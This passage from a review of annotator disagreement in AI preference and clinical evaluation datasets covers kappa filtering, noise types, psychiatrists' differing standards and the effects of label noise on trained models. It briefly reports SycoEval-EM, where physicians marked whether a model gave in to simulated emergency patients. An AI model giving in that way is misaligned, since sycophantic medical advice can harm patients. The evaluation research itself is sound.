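The share of split cases also depends on how many people judge each case. If each rater has a 90 percent chance of choosing the more popular verdict, two raters will split on 18 percent of cases and four raters on 34 percent. MultiPref's 39 percent therefore doesn't show that its raters disagreed more than the HealthBench physicians, who split on 22.5 percent of cases, usually with two verdicts per case.

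### Why published kappas are often much higher

Some preference datasets have kappas of 0.8 or 0.9, but developers usually calculate these after removing many of the disagreements.

In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the instructions, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest scores for each sample. It reached 0.791 after they removed another 10 percent of the samples, on which raters still differed by more than two points. These steps removed about half of all the ratings. Clearer instructions can make raters agree more, but removing outlying scores raises kappa even if the raters are no better.

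If five people chose between answers A and B by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so a researcher who kept only the three most similar verdicts would find perfect agreement on every pair. This effect was weaker in HelpSteer2 because most answers had only three raters and the scale had five levels.

Filtering improved agreement more for some qualities than for others. Kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to only 0.428. Nearly all the answers were coherent, averaging 3.6 on a scale coded from 0 to 4, so kappa was low for the same reason as with rare findings on X-rays.

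*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise in agreement when raters chose directly between the same answers. Raters had to say which answer was better and by how much, and could not declare a tie. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar choices per pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely. It reached 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, as when two raters slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other.

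The filtered data has cleaner labels for training a model, but the 0.878 doesn't measure how often a new rater would agree with those labels on an ordinary pair, and the raw 0.489 is a better guide to that.

### Experts and crowd workers

The available comparisons don't show that experts agree more than crowd workers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators needed work experience in software engineering to judge programming answers and a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers. Weighted kappa was 0.897 for programming, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.896 for general questions, where the entry requirements were lower.

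These nearly identical values come from filtered data, and filtering can hide differences between groups. The groups also judged answers to different prompts. Software engineers might agree more than general raters when judging the same answers, but show similar agreement here because programming answers are harder to judge.

MultiPref allows a fairer comparison because crowd workers and experts judged the same pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of them. Jha does not report how often the two crowd workers disagreed. However, on 27.6 percent of pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other, so the crowd workers must have agreed on at least that many. If agreement in one group were independent of agreement in the other, the crowd workers would have agreed on 0.276 / 0.499,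 or about 55 percent. The true rate is probably lower, since some pairs are easy for everyone. The experts' agreement rate of 49.9 percent falls between 28 and 55 percent, so either group could have agreed more.

Experts may judge answers better than crowd workers without agreeing with each other more often. Two programmers might choose different answers because they notice different flaws in the code, while two crowd workers might both choose the answer that looks tidier.

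### Does the grading format matter?

The next table compares kappas before filtering. The HealthBench and GDPval values are estimates from the published agreement rates.

| Data | What the raters did | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Marked a criterion as met or not met | Physicians | about 0.36 |
| GDPval | Compared a model's work with a professional's | Professionals | at most 0.42 |
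| MultiPref | Chose between two answers, with ties | Crowd workers and experts | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scored each answer from 1 to 5 | General raters | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Same scores, converted into preferences | General raters | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Chose between two answers, without ties | General raters | 0.489 |

The three HelpSteer2 rows are the most comparable because they cover largely the same answers. Agreement was about the same whether raters scored an answer or chose between two. It was lower when researchers inferred the choice by subtracting one score from the other, probably because the difference contains the errors in both scores. The studies may have counted slightly different sets of verdicts, so small gaps between these values don't mean much.

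Two grading formats can also produce different labels even when annotators agree about equally often within each one. Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 for the answers in 500 pairs and, separately, choices between the two answers in each pair. The two formats conflicted on 58 percent of the pairs, counting a tie against a win as a conflict. Random picks among "first", "second" and "equal" would have conflicted with the scores on 67 percent. People tended to give higher scores to answers that packed in more information, but to choose the more accurate answer when they saw two side by side.

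In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, scores and choices had a correlation of 0.90. The same people gave both, one right after the other, and the researchers calculated the correlation after filtering and averaging. Bansal and colleagues collected the two formats independently, which gave raters less reason to be consistent. Even in HelpSteer2-Preference, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, because a five-point scale was too coarse to record these preferences.

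Finer scales are not always better. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) used rubrics that described each of five levels, but for some criteria even experts had trouble telling the levels apart. It switched to yes-or-no verdicts for those criteria.

Some evidence suggests that yes-or-no questions raise agreement, but it comes from language models acting as graders. *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2025) split broad criteria into yes-or-no checklists, and average agreement among 12 models rose by 0.45. It is unclear whether agreement among physicians would rise as much. The HealthBench physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on written criteria, and their kappa of about 0.36 was lower than that of the general raters who chose freely between HelpSteer2 answers. The questions and raters differed, so this comparison doesn't show that rubrics reduce agreement. A fair test would have the same experts judge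 the same answers in both formats, which none of these studies did.

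## Why do experts disagree?

Experts disagree partly because they make mistakes, but also because they lack information, interpret the question differently or have different ideas of a good answer. Suppose two physicians grade a chatbot's reply to the parent of a feverish child, and only one marks the criterion "tells the parent when to seek emergency care" as met. The other may have overlooked a sentence. The parent may not have mentioned the child's age, so one physician imagines a six-year-old and the other a newborn, for whom a fever can be an emergency. They may differ on how specific the advice has to be. The instructions may leave unclear whether a nurse's telephone line counts as emergency care. Or the physicians may follow different professional standards, with one routinely sending doubtful cases to hospital and the other trying to spare families needless visits.

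The training file shows one "met" and one "not met" whatever the cause of the disagreement. To tell the causes apart, researchers look for patterns across many verdicts or ask the raters for their reasons.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) study unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, which they call noise. Unlike label noise, it can be measured without knowing the right answer. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They use "bias" only for errors that most people make in the same direction.

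They distinguish three kinds of noise. *Level noise* means that some raters are stricter than others on average. *Pattern noise* means that the differences between raters vary from case to case, for instance because a generally harsh judge is lenient towards young offenders. *Occasion noise* means that the same rater judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because she is tired or in a hurry. The following invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, contain all three.

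| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Physician B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Physician C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Physician A, a month later | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Physician B ranks the answers exactly as Physician A does but scores each two points lower, which is level noise. Physician C gives the same average score as Physician A but ranks the answers in the opposite order, which is pattern noise. The changes in Physician A's own scores are occasion noise. Without the last row, nobody could tell how much of the difference between A and C was lasting rather than chance variation on the day.

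*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of physicians and found examples of each kind. In one study, some intensive care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. The review classifies this as pattern noise, but by the definitions above it is level noise. In another study, surgeons judged the same 19 test cases on two occasions, and on 12 of the cases at least 20 percent of the responses changed. More than 90 percent of the surgeons gave the same response as each other on only five of the 19 cases, but agreement was above 95 percent on eight of nine control cases.

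These categories describe the form of a disagreement, and several causes can produce the same form. A physician may give low scores because she is strict about everything or because she insists on one thing that most answers lack. Kahneman also points out, in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, since it only appears in the statistics of many judgements.

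### How much depends on the physician in HealthBench?

In HealthBench, physicians marked whether chatbot answers met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas used these verdicts to estimate where the variation between them comes from. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and modelled each verdict as an overall average plus an effect for the physician, an effect for the criterion and a residual. The physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance, the criterion for 15.8 percent and the residual for 81.8 percent.

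Level noise, the variation in how strict physicians are on average, is small. A physician who is one standard deviation stricter than average marks "met" about 7 percentage points less often. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points. Excluding the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore do almost nothing to clean these labels.

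Most of the 15.8 percent attributed to the criterion arises because models meet some criteria more often than others, not because physicians disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas examined which cases the physicians disagreed on, the criterion accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance.

They interpret the residual as the sum of pattern noise and occasion noise. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also contains real differences between answers. If one answer tells the parent to call an ambulance and another does not, two physicians may agree that the first meets the criterion and the second fails it, but much of that difference would still be in the residual.

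The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. Two physicians who grade the same case disagree about 22 percent of the time. The variance of their verdicts is 0.5 when one is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 when they match, so the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.181. Subtracting the small part due to physicians' general strictness gives the following estimates.

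| Source of variation in verdicts | Published share | Estimated share with cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Cases under the same criterion differ | part of the residual | about 23% |
| Physicians disagree on the same case for other reasons | part of the residual | about 58% |

More than a quarter of the residual is probably agreement about real differences. The remaining 58 percent is still the largest share, and it includes slips, pattern noise and occasion noise. Nobody can divide it further because no physician graded the same case twice.

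### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether the medical situation itself made physicians disagree. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on a description of each prompt. Some prompts lacked information or had ambiguous wording, which a follow-up question could fix. Others were uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. The rest involved no particular uncertainty.

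Physicians split on 28.0 percent of the cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2 percent of the cases without uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the only uncertainty was medical, they split on 13.4 percent, an odds ratio of 1.01. The margin of error on the second ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so medical uncertainty could still have a modest effect. Perhaps it made little difference because physicians mostly agree that a good answer to an unsettled question should admit the uncertainty and lay out the options.

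Missing context is associated with disagreement, but part of this association may come from the grading criteria and not from the gaps in the prompts. Some HealthBench criteria cover whether a model sought the information it lacked, and physicians split on 30 percent of the cases in that group, more than in any other. Prompts with missing context presumably come with such criteria more often, and Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for this.

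Borgohain and Mariathas are cautious for a different reason. They expect most of the disagreement to remain even if developers write better prompts, because the descriptions of the prompts explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in whether physicians split. That figure understates how much better prompts could help. A split either happens or it doesn't, so even someone who knew each case's exact risk of a split would fail to predict most of them. If filling in missing context lowered the split rate for the prompts that lack it from 28.0 to 13.2 percent, about 31 percent of all the splits in the sample would disappear. That would be a substantial improvement, but it assumes the association is causal.

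### Three psychiatrists with different outlooks

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) went further and asked the raters to explain their scores. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences.

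Agreement was still poor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, so at most about 30 percent of the variation in scores for any quality came from differences between the answers. Disagreement varied only slightly by topic on the five-point scale. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those that might support self-harm, and 0.46 for answers about ADHD, the lowest of any topic. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, but raters disagreed marginally more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

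The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Expert C gave a score of 2 to 92 percent of all answers and to 96 percent of those that Expert A scored 4, so Expert C's score hardly depended on Expert A's. This pattern suggests a simpler explanation than that of Jafari and colleagues, who take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

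A constant gap like this is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though the two raters never ranked two answers differently. The disagreement about boundaries therefore looks mainly like level noise.

The interviews showed the reason for the gap. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both understood the question, but they disagreed about what an AI should tell its users.

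Jafari and colleagues found that each psychiatrist's scores reflected a broader outlook. Expert A, who gave the highest average score (4.19), first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether a person would keep talking and seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C, who averaged 3.64, paid particular attention to culture, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. Expert B also noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

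### What three raters can show

The study shows that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after joint training. Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof and say the study needs to be repeated with other panels. The study can't show how common each outlook is, because only one person represented each. Another psychiatrist who puts safety first might score quite differently from Expert A. The researchers also chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, who may disagree more than colleagues from the same clinic would.

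The interviews took place after the scoring, and people explaining earlier decisions may give reasons that didn't guide them at the time. None of the psychiatrists scored an answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise. A low ICC can also arise when the answers are similar in quality, and all four models may have produced mostly decent answers.

Jafari and colleagues also argue that Expert C's scores are coherent, because this psychiatrist found the answers less helpful and more harmful than the other experts did. But they describe the harm scales inconsistently, first defining 5 as the best score and later treating it as the most harmful. Expert C's averages of more than 4.7 on these scales could therefore mean that the psychiatrist judged the answers either dangerous or safe.

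*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) gives some support to the idea that clinicians apply different standards. Clinicians wrote their own grading criteria for individual cases, and the researchers used each clinician's criteria to rank ten outputs of the same AI system. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between clinicians was 0.55 in one experiment and 0.38 to 0.43 in three later ones. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.38 means that two clinicians' criteria put about 69 percent of the pairs of outputs in the same order. The later outputs had more similar scores, which makes any ranking less stable, so different standards probably explain only part of the disagreement.

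Agreement also varies within one field. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items involving emotional support from language models. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed the user, 0.69 for how much it reframed the problem and 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. With so few items, the last value could be from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, the results suggest that mental health experts can agree well on some qualities of an answer, so the psychiatrists' low agreement should not be generalized to the whole field.

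### Ten reasons for preferring different answers

When raters choose between two answers, there is often no criterion to misread, so other causes of disagreement matter more. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters' preferences diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was clearly preferred by at least one rater. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns total more than 100 percent.

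| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal or warning on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model claims to be able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
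| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Answer length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Raters also disagreed when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does and the other started to act like one, and the prompt allowed either.

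Errors in the answers, such as a false claim about a mathematical method, played a part in only 14 and 24 percent of the disagreements. Some raters may have missed these errors or considered them less serious. The taxonomy has no category for raters' own mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or reading carelessly. The text of the answers doesn't show these mistakes, and someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can nearly always find a difference in length or format. The taxonomy therefore probably overstates how often raters had a considered reason to differ.

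The percentages are also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs per dataset, and three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 14 percent is consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 22 percent. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Most of the raters were not specialists, so physicians comparing medical answers might disagree more often about errors and less often about formatting.

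### Verdicts without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preference to begin with, although sorting disagreements by cause assumes that they do. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where the political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that some people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a *non-attitude* and distinguish it from a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.

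To look for this in AI data, they searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar texts more than once on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 repeated ratings of identical exchanges that differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

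Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. They counted a case as a non-attitude if the text gave no plausible basis for a preference, so they had to classify an inconsistent rating of a greeting that way, even if the rater had moved the slider carelessly.

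The other dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often a person's ratings of equivalent prompts differ. People rated how harmful prompts were, and some prompts were rewordings of others. In 71 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. Most ratings were fairly stable, but a sizable minority depended on the wording or on when the person gave them.

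These unstable ratings do not cancel out. More consistent raters judged the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. These differences may partly reflect the limits of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent.

The raters in both datasets were not specialists, and nobody has shown that physicians' preferences between chatbot answers are equally unstable. However, the cases of surgeons reversing their decisions and pathologists changing their diagnoses of atypia suggest that expertise alone doesn't prevent instability. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chooses the same answer three times out of four still has a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn from.

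### What instructions, context and training can remove

Clearer instructions help most when raters disagree about what to look for. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and marked whether the model had given in to the patient. Each physician marked that it had in about 45 percent of the conversations, and their kappa was 0.936. Physicians can therefore agree closely on a concrete event, but the study did not compare clear instructions with vague ones. HelpSteer2 comes closer to a before-and-after test, and agreement rose after the researchers clarified the instructions. But they also filtered raters and scores at that stage, so the instructions account for only part of the increase.

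Sibony and Sunstein recommend dividing a broad judgement into several narrower ones. HealthBench does this, yet its physicians still disagree on more than a fifth of cases. Given a criterion such as "gives appropriate advice", they may still disagree about what "appropriate" means. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement on criteria that called for value judgements.

Adding context should reduce disagreement when raters imagine different patients or readers, as the HealthBench results suggest. The worried parent could give the child's age, and a user who asks for a comparison of necklaces could say whether they want a quick answer. But more information does not always make experts agree. In a survey described by Dlugos and colleagues, neurosurgeons estimated how likely patients with severe brain injuries were to recover within six months. The middle half of their estimates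 ranged from 10 to 40 percent in the control group and from 10 to 50 percent in the group given evidence-based forecasts. The surgeons may have disagreed about how far to trust the forecasts or how they applied to the individual patient.

Training can align thresholds by showing raters what a 3 or a 4 looks like. The psychiatrists' 90 minutes of practice did not align theirs, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so their agreement might have been worse without the practice. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would help, because the psychiatrists might learn to conform to the group while keeping their own views.

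These measures do little about slips and occasion noise, which require a second reading or another rater. Non-attitudes require a different remedy, such as letting raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people would rather not choose.

Instructions can also make raters with different professional standards give the same verdict. A developer could settle the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries by requiring answers to remind the user that they are talking to an AI. Expert A and Expert C would then have little reason to score the same answer differently. Their labels would agree because the developer had chosen a standard, and another developer could reasonably choose the opposite one.

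## What do wrong labels do to the model trained on them?

A model can still learn the right answers from a training set with random errors, but it needs more data. If the raters share an error, the model learns it too, and more data does not help. This applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a nodule is malignant.

### Random flips

Suppose every label is "yes" or "no", and each has the same chance e of being wrong. Take all the scans that look a certain way, and let p be the share of them that really show cancer. The training set then says "yes" for the cancers with a correct label, p(1 − e), and for the healthy scans with a wrong one, (1 − p)e. Together these give

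observed share of "yes" = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 20 percent of labels are flipped at random, a true share of 0.9 for one label becomes an observed share of 0.74, and a true share of 0.1 becomes 0.26. As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the observed share is above one half exactly when the true share is. A model that chooses the more common label therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

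*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that the same formula applies to a model's error rate. If a share e of the labels are flipped, a model that is wrong on a share r of cases disagrees with the labels on e + (1 − 2e)r of them. The better of two models therefore still agrees more with the labels, but its lead shrinks. With 20 percent of labels flipped, models with true error rates of 10 and 15 percent disagree with the labels on 26 and 29 percent of cases. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases, so the data needed grow roughly as 1 / (1 − 2e)².

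| Share of labels flipped | Gap between two models shrinks to | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

No algorithm can avoid this increase in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the same factor applies in the worst case even to a learner on a quantum computer.

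Random flips do distort the probabilities a model outputs. Suppose a hospital wants a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5 percent. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped, even scans with no chance of cancer are labeled "yes" one time in five, so a hospital using a model that reproduces those labels would send everyone for a biopsy. The model would still rank the scans correctly, and a developer who knows e can recover the true share by solving the formula for p.

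One-sided errors can make a model's predictions wrong even at a threshold of one half. If radiologists miss 60 percent of cancers at random and never raise a false alarm, a case with probability p of cancer is labeled "yes" with probability 0.4p, which is at most 0.4. A model that chooses the more common label therefore never reports cancer.

With more than two categories, models can tolerate more random errors because the wrong labels are spread over several alternatives. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain neural networks can reach the best possible decisions if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. This limit is 50 percent for two categories and 90 percent for ten.

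An early experiment came close to this limit. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, only about 11 percent of the labels were correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network trained on them still recognized 91 percent of the digits in a clean test set.

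With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Including randomly labeled images, the training set grew from about 22,000 to 510,000 images, a factor of about 23. The theory predicts a similar factor of about 21, or (51/11)², because the share of reliable labels, which corresponds to 1 − 2e here, fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

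Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones. A hospital with a fixed number of scans is worse off, because every wrong label takes the place of a correct one.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose 5 percent of cancers are of a flat type that every radiologist mistakes for a scar. Radiologists will label all of these lesions benign, whether the training set contains a thousand scans or a million. A model that learns the labels perfectly will miss every flat cancer, and the developer can discover the mistake only with evidence from outside the training set, such as biopsies or later scans.

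An error can have this effect even if some annotators don't make it. If 30 percent of radiologists misread flat cancers, a model with enough data can still learn the right answer because most of the labels are correct, but if 60 percent misread them, it learns the wrong one. If flat cancers are 5 percent of all cancers, a 60 percent error rate on them gives only 3 percent of all cancers a wrong label, so a low average error rate doesn't show that a training set is safe.

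Software that extracts labels from written reports can mislabel data on a large scale. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that this software is unreliable with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and that a model can appear accurate when its developers test it against equally flawed labels.

Label quality can also differ between groups of patients. In *Quality Sentinel*, Chen, Zhou and Yuille (2024) trained a model to estimate how closely organ outlines in public datasets match careful manual ones. Its estimates were higher for male and younger patients. Models trained on these outlines may therefore work worse for women and older people, although the estimates could be less accurate for some groups.

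*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared random label errors with errors that depended on the image. The experiment used everyday photographs in ten categories, with about 40 percent mislabelled in both the training and test sets.

| Type of error | Model | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the wrong labels |
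|---|---|---|---|
| Random | First | 73.3% | 45.2% |
| Random | Second | 80.2% | 48.9% |
| Dependent on the image | First | 69.9% | 45.9% |
| Dependent on the image | Second | 65.8% | 46.5% |

The better model still scored higher when the errors were random, as the formula predicts, but the worse model scored higher when the errors depended on the image. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that a model can learn some of the same errors that the test labels contain, and those mistakes are then scored as correct.

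### Can a model outperform the experts who taught it?

A model can outperform its raters if their errors are mostly random. Suppose each radiologist misjudges 20 percent of nodules at random. If a model is trained on thousands of similar nodules, with one radiologist's label for each, the errors average out, and the model could correctly classify nearly every nodule whose appearance shows whether it is malignant. It can't correct errors that the radiologists share or distinguish between benign and malignant nodules that look identical.

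Experts' errors are usually a mixture of random and systematic ones. The pathologists who reread breast biopsies often changed their own diagnosis of atypia, and a model could average out much of that inconsistency. But if pathologists in general tend to judge atypia too mildly, the model will learn to do the same.

*Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared two sources of training labels for 115 patients who had an MRI scan before surgeons removed the prostate. Radiologists had outlined suspicious areas on the scans. A pathologist later outlined the cancer on the removed tissue, and software mapped those outlines onto the scans. The radiologists' outlines were on average about 68 percent as large as the pathologist's. In 11 percent of patients, the radiologists had outlined nothing although there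 was a significant cancer.

The researchers trained the same network on each kind of label, using 75 of the patients. They measured performance by *AUC*, roughly the chance that a model gives a cancerous area a higher score than a healthy one (0.5 is guessing). They then tested on the other 40 patients, using the pathologist's outlines as the reference standard. The AUC was 0.87 after training on radiologists' labels and 0.90 after training on the pathologist's. A second group of patients had only radiologists' labels, which biopsies had confirmed. On this group, the network trained on radiologists' labels did better, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.81.

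Both gaps are small for samples of this size, and the two groups of patients differed. One of the four network designs tested also did slightly better with radiologists' labels in the first group. Still, one would expect a reversal if each network had learned the habits of the people who labeled its training data, because radiologists' labels don't penalize a model for missing the cancers that radiologists miss.

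The radiologists' own outlines had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.84 against the various pathology labels, while the network trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.87. This comparison favours the network because it gives graded scores, which usually produce a higher AUC than yes-or-no outlines. The study is therefore stronger evidence that better labels existed than that the network outperformed the radiologists.

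### Memorizing wrong labels

Large neural networks can both learn general patterns and memorize individual cases. They can even fit a training set perfectly when its labels are pure noise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that they learn simple patterns before they memorize.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes two phases of training. In the first, the correct labels dominate because they follow common patterns and push the network in a consistent direction, while random errors push it in many directions and largely cancel out. At this stage, the network often gives the right answer even for training cases with a wrong label. In the second phase, it memorizes the wrong labels and loses some of this accuracy.

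Developers can therefore try stopping training early, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) suggests. Knowing when to stop is difficult, but it is much easier with some clean labels to check against.

The damage from wrong labels depends on the network and how it learns. When Bernhardt and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 5,000 photographs, its accuracy was 73.6 percent with clean labels and 64.1 percent when 30 percent of the labels were wrong. A network that had first learned from unlabelled images lost much less, going from 80.7 to 78.7 percent. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites theoretical work on settings in which memorizing wrong labels barely affects a model's accuracy on new cases. Presumably a network can sometimes memorize one mislabelled scan without changing its predictions for others.

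Human labeling errors are harder to deal with than labels flipped at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorized human errors more easily than artificial ones at the same error rate. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images. If several people label fluffy dogs as cats, the network can learn those errors as a pattern, whereas a random flip on a clear picture of a dog conflicts with what the network has learned from other images. Experiments with random flips therefore probably understate the harm that experts' errors do.

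### Inaccurate outlines

Many medical labels are outlines of an organ or a tumour. Researchers compare two outlines using the *Dice score*, which has the same formula as the F1 score but counts pixels instead of tumour cells. It is 1 if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

For *Importance of the Quality of Annotation* (LaBella, Kop and colleagues, 2026), a urologist outlined the prostate on 119 MRI scans. The researchers altered the outlines on the 72 training scans. On each slice, the outline had an equal chance of staying the same, growing or shrinking, with any change made by a set distance between 1 and 10 millimetres. They trained one network for each distance and one on the original outlines, and tested all of them on 24 scans with unaltered outlines.

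| Size of the alteration | Dice between two altered versions of the same outline | Dice between the network's outlines and the originals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| 3 mm | 0.89 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.81 | 0.903 |
| 7 mm | 0.74 | 0.897 |
| 10 mm | 0.65 | 0.856 |

LaBella and colleagues conclude that even variation of up to 5 millimetres in the training labels did not meaningfully reduce the network's performance, because the differences from the original were not statistically significant. But with 24 test scans and one training run per distance, the study could easily have missed a small loss.

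The study's design also helped the network in two ways. First, the alterations went inwards and outwards equally often, so they tended to cancel out. If every rater drew the prostate 5 millimetres too large, the network would learn to do the same. Second, the researchers used 23 scans with unaltered outlines to choose the best point in training, which a developer with only inaccurate outlines would have had to guess. That point came after 257 rounds with the original labels, but after about 150 to 170 with three of the four largest alterations, which fits the idea that networks memorize errors late.

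Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (*Good Enough?*, 2025) studied less regular errors. They took four collections of abdominal scans, of 100 to 5,200 cases each, and replaced the original outlines with outlines drawn by seven existing AI models. They then trained a new network on each version and tested it against the original outlines.

Better labels generally produced better networks, but the gains shrank as the labels approached the originals. In the largest collection, performance levelled off early, which Jaus and colleagues take as a sign that more data can compensate for imperfect labels. That compensation is limited if the labelling model makes the same mistake on every scan.

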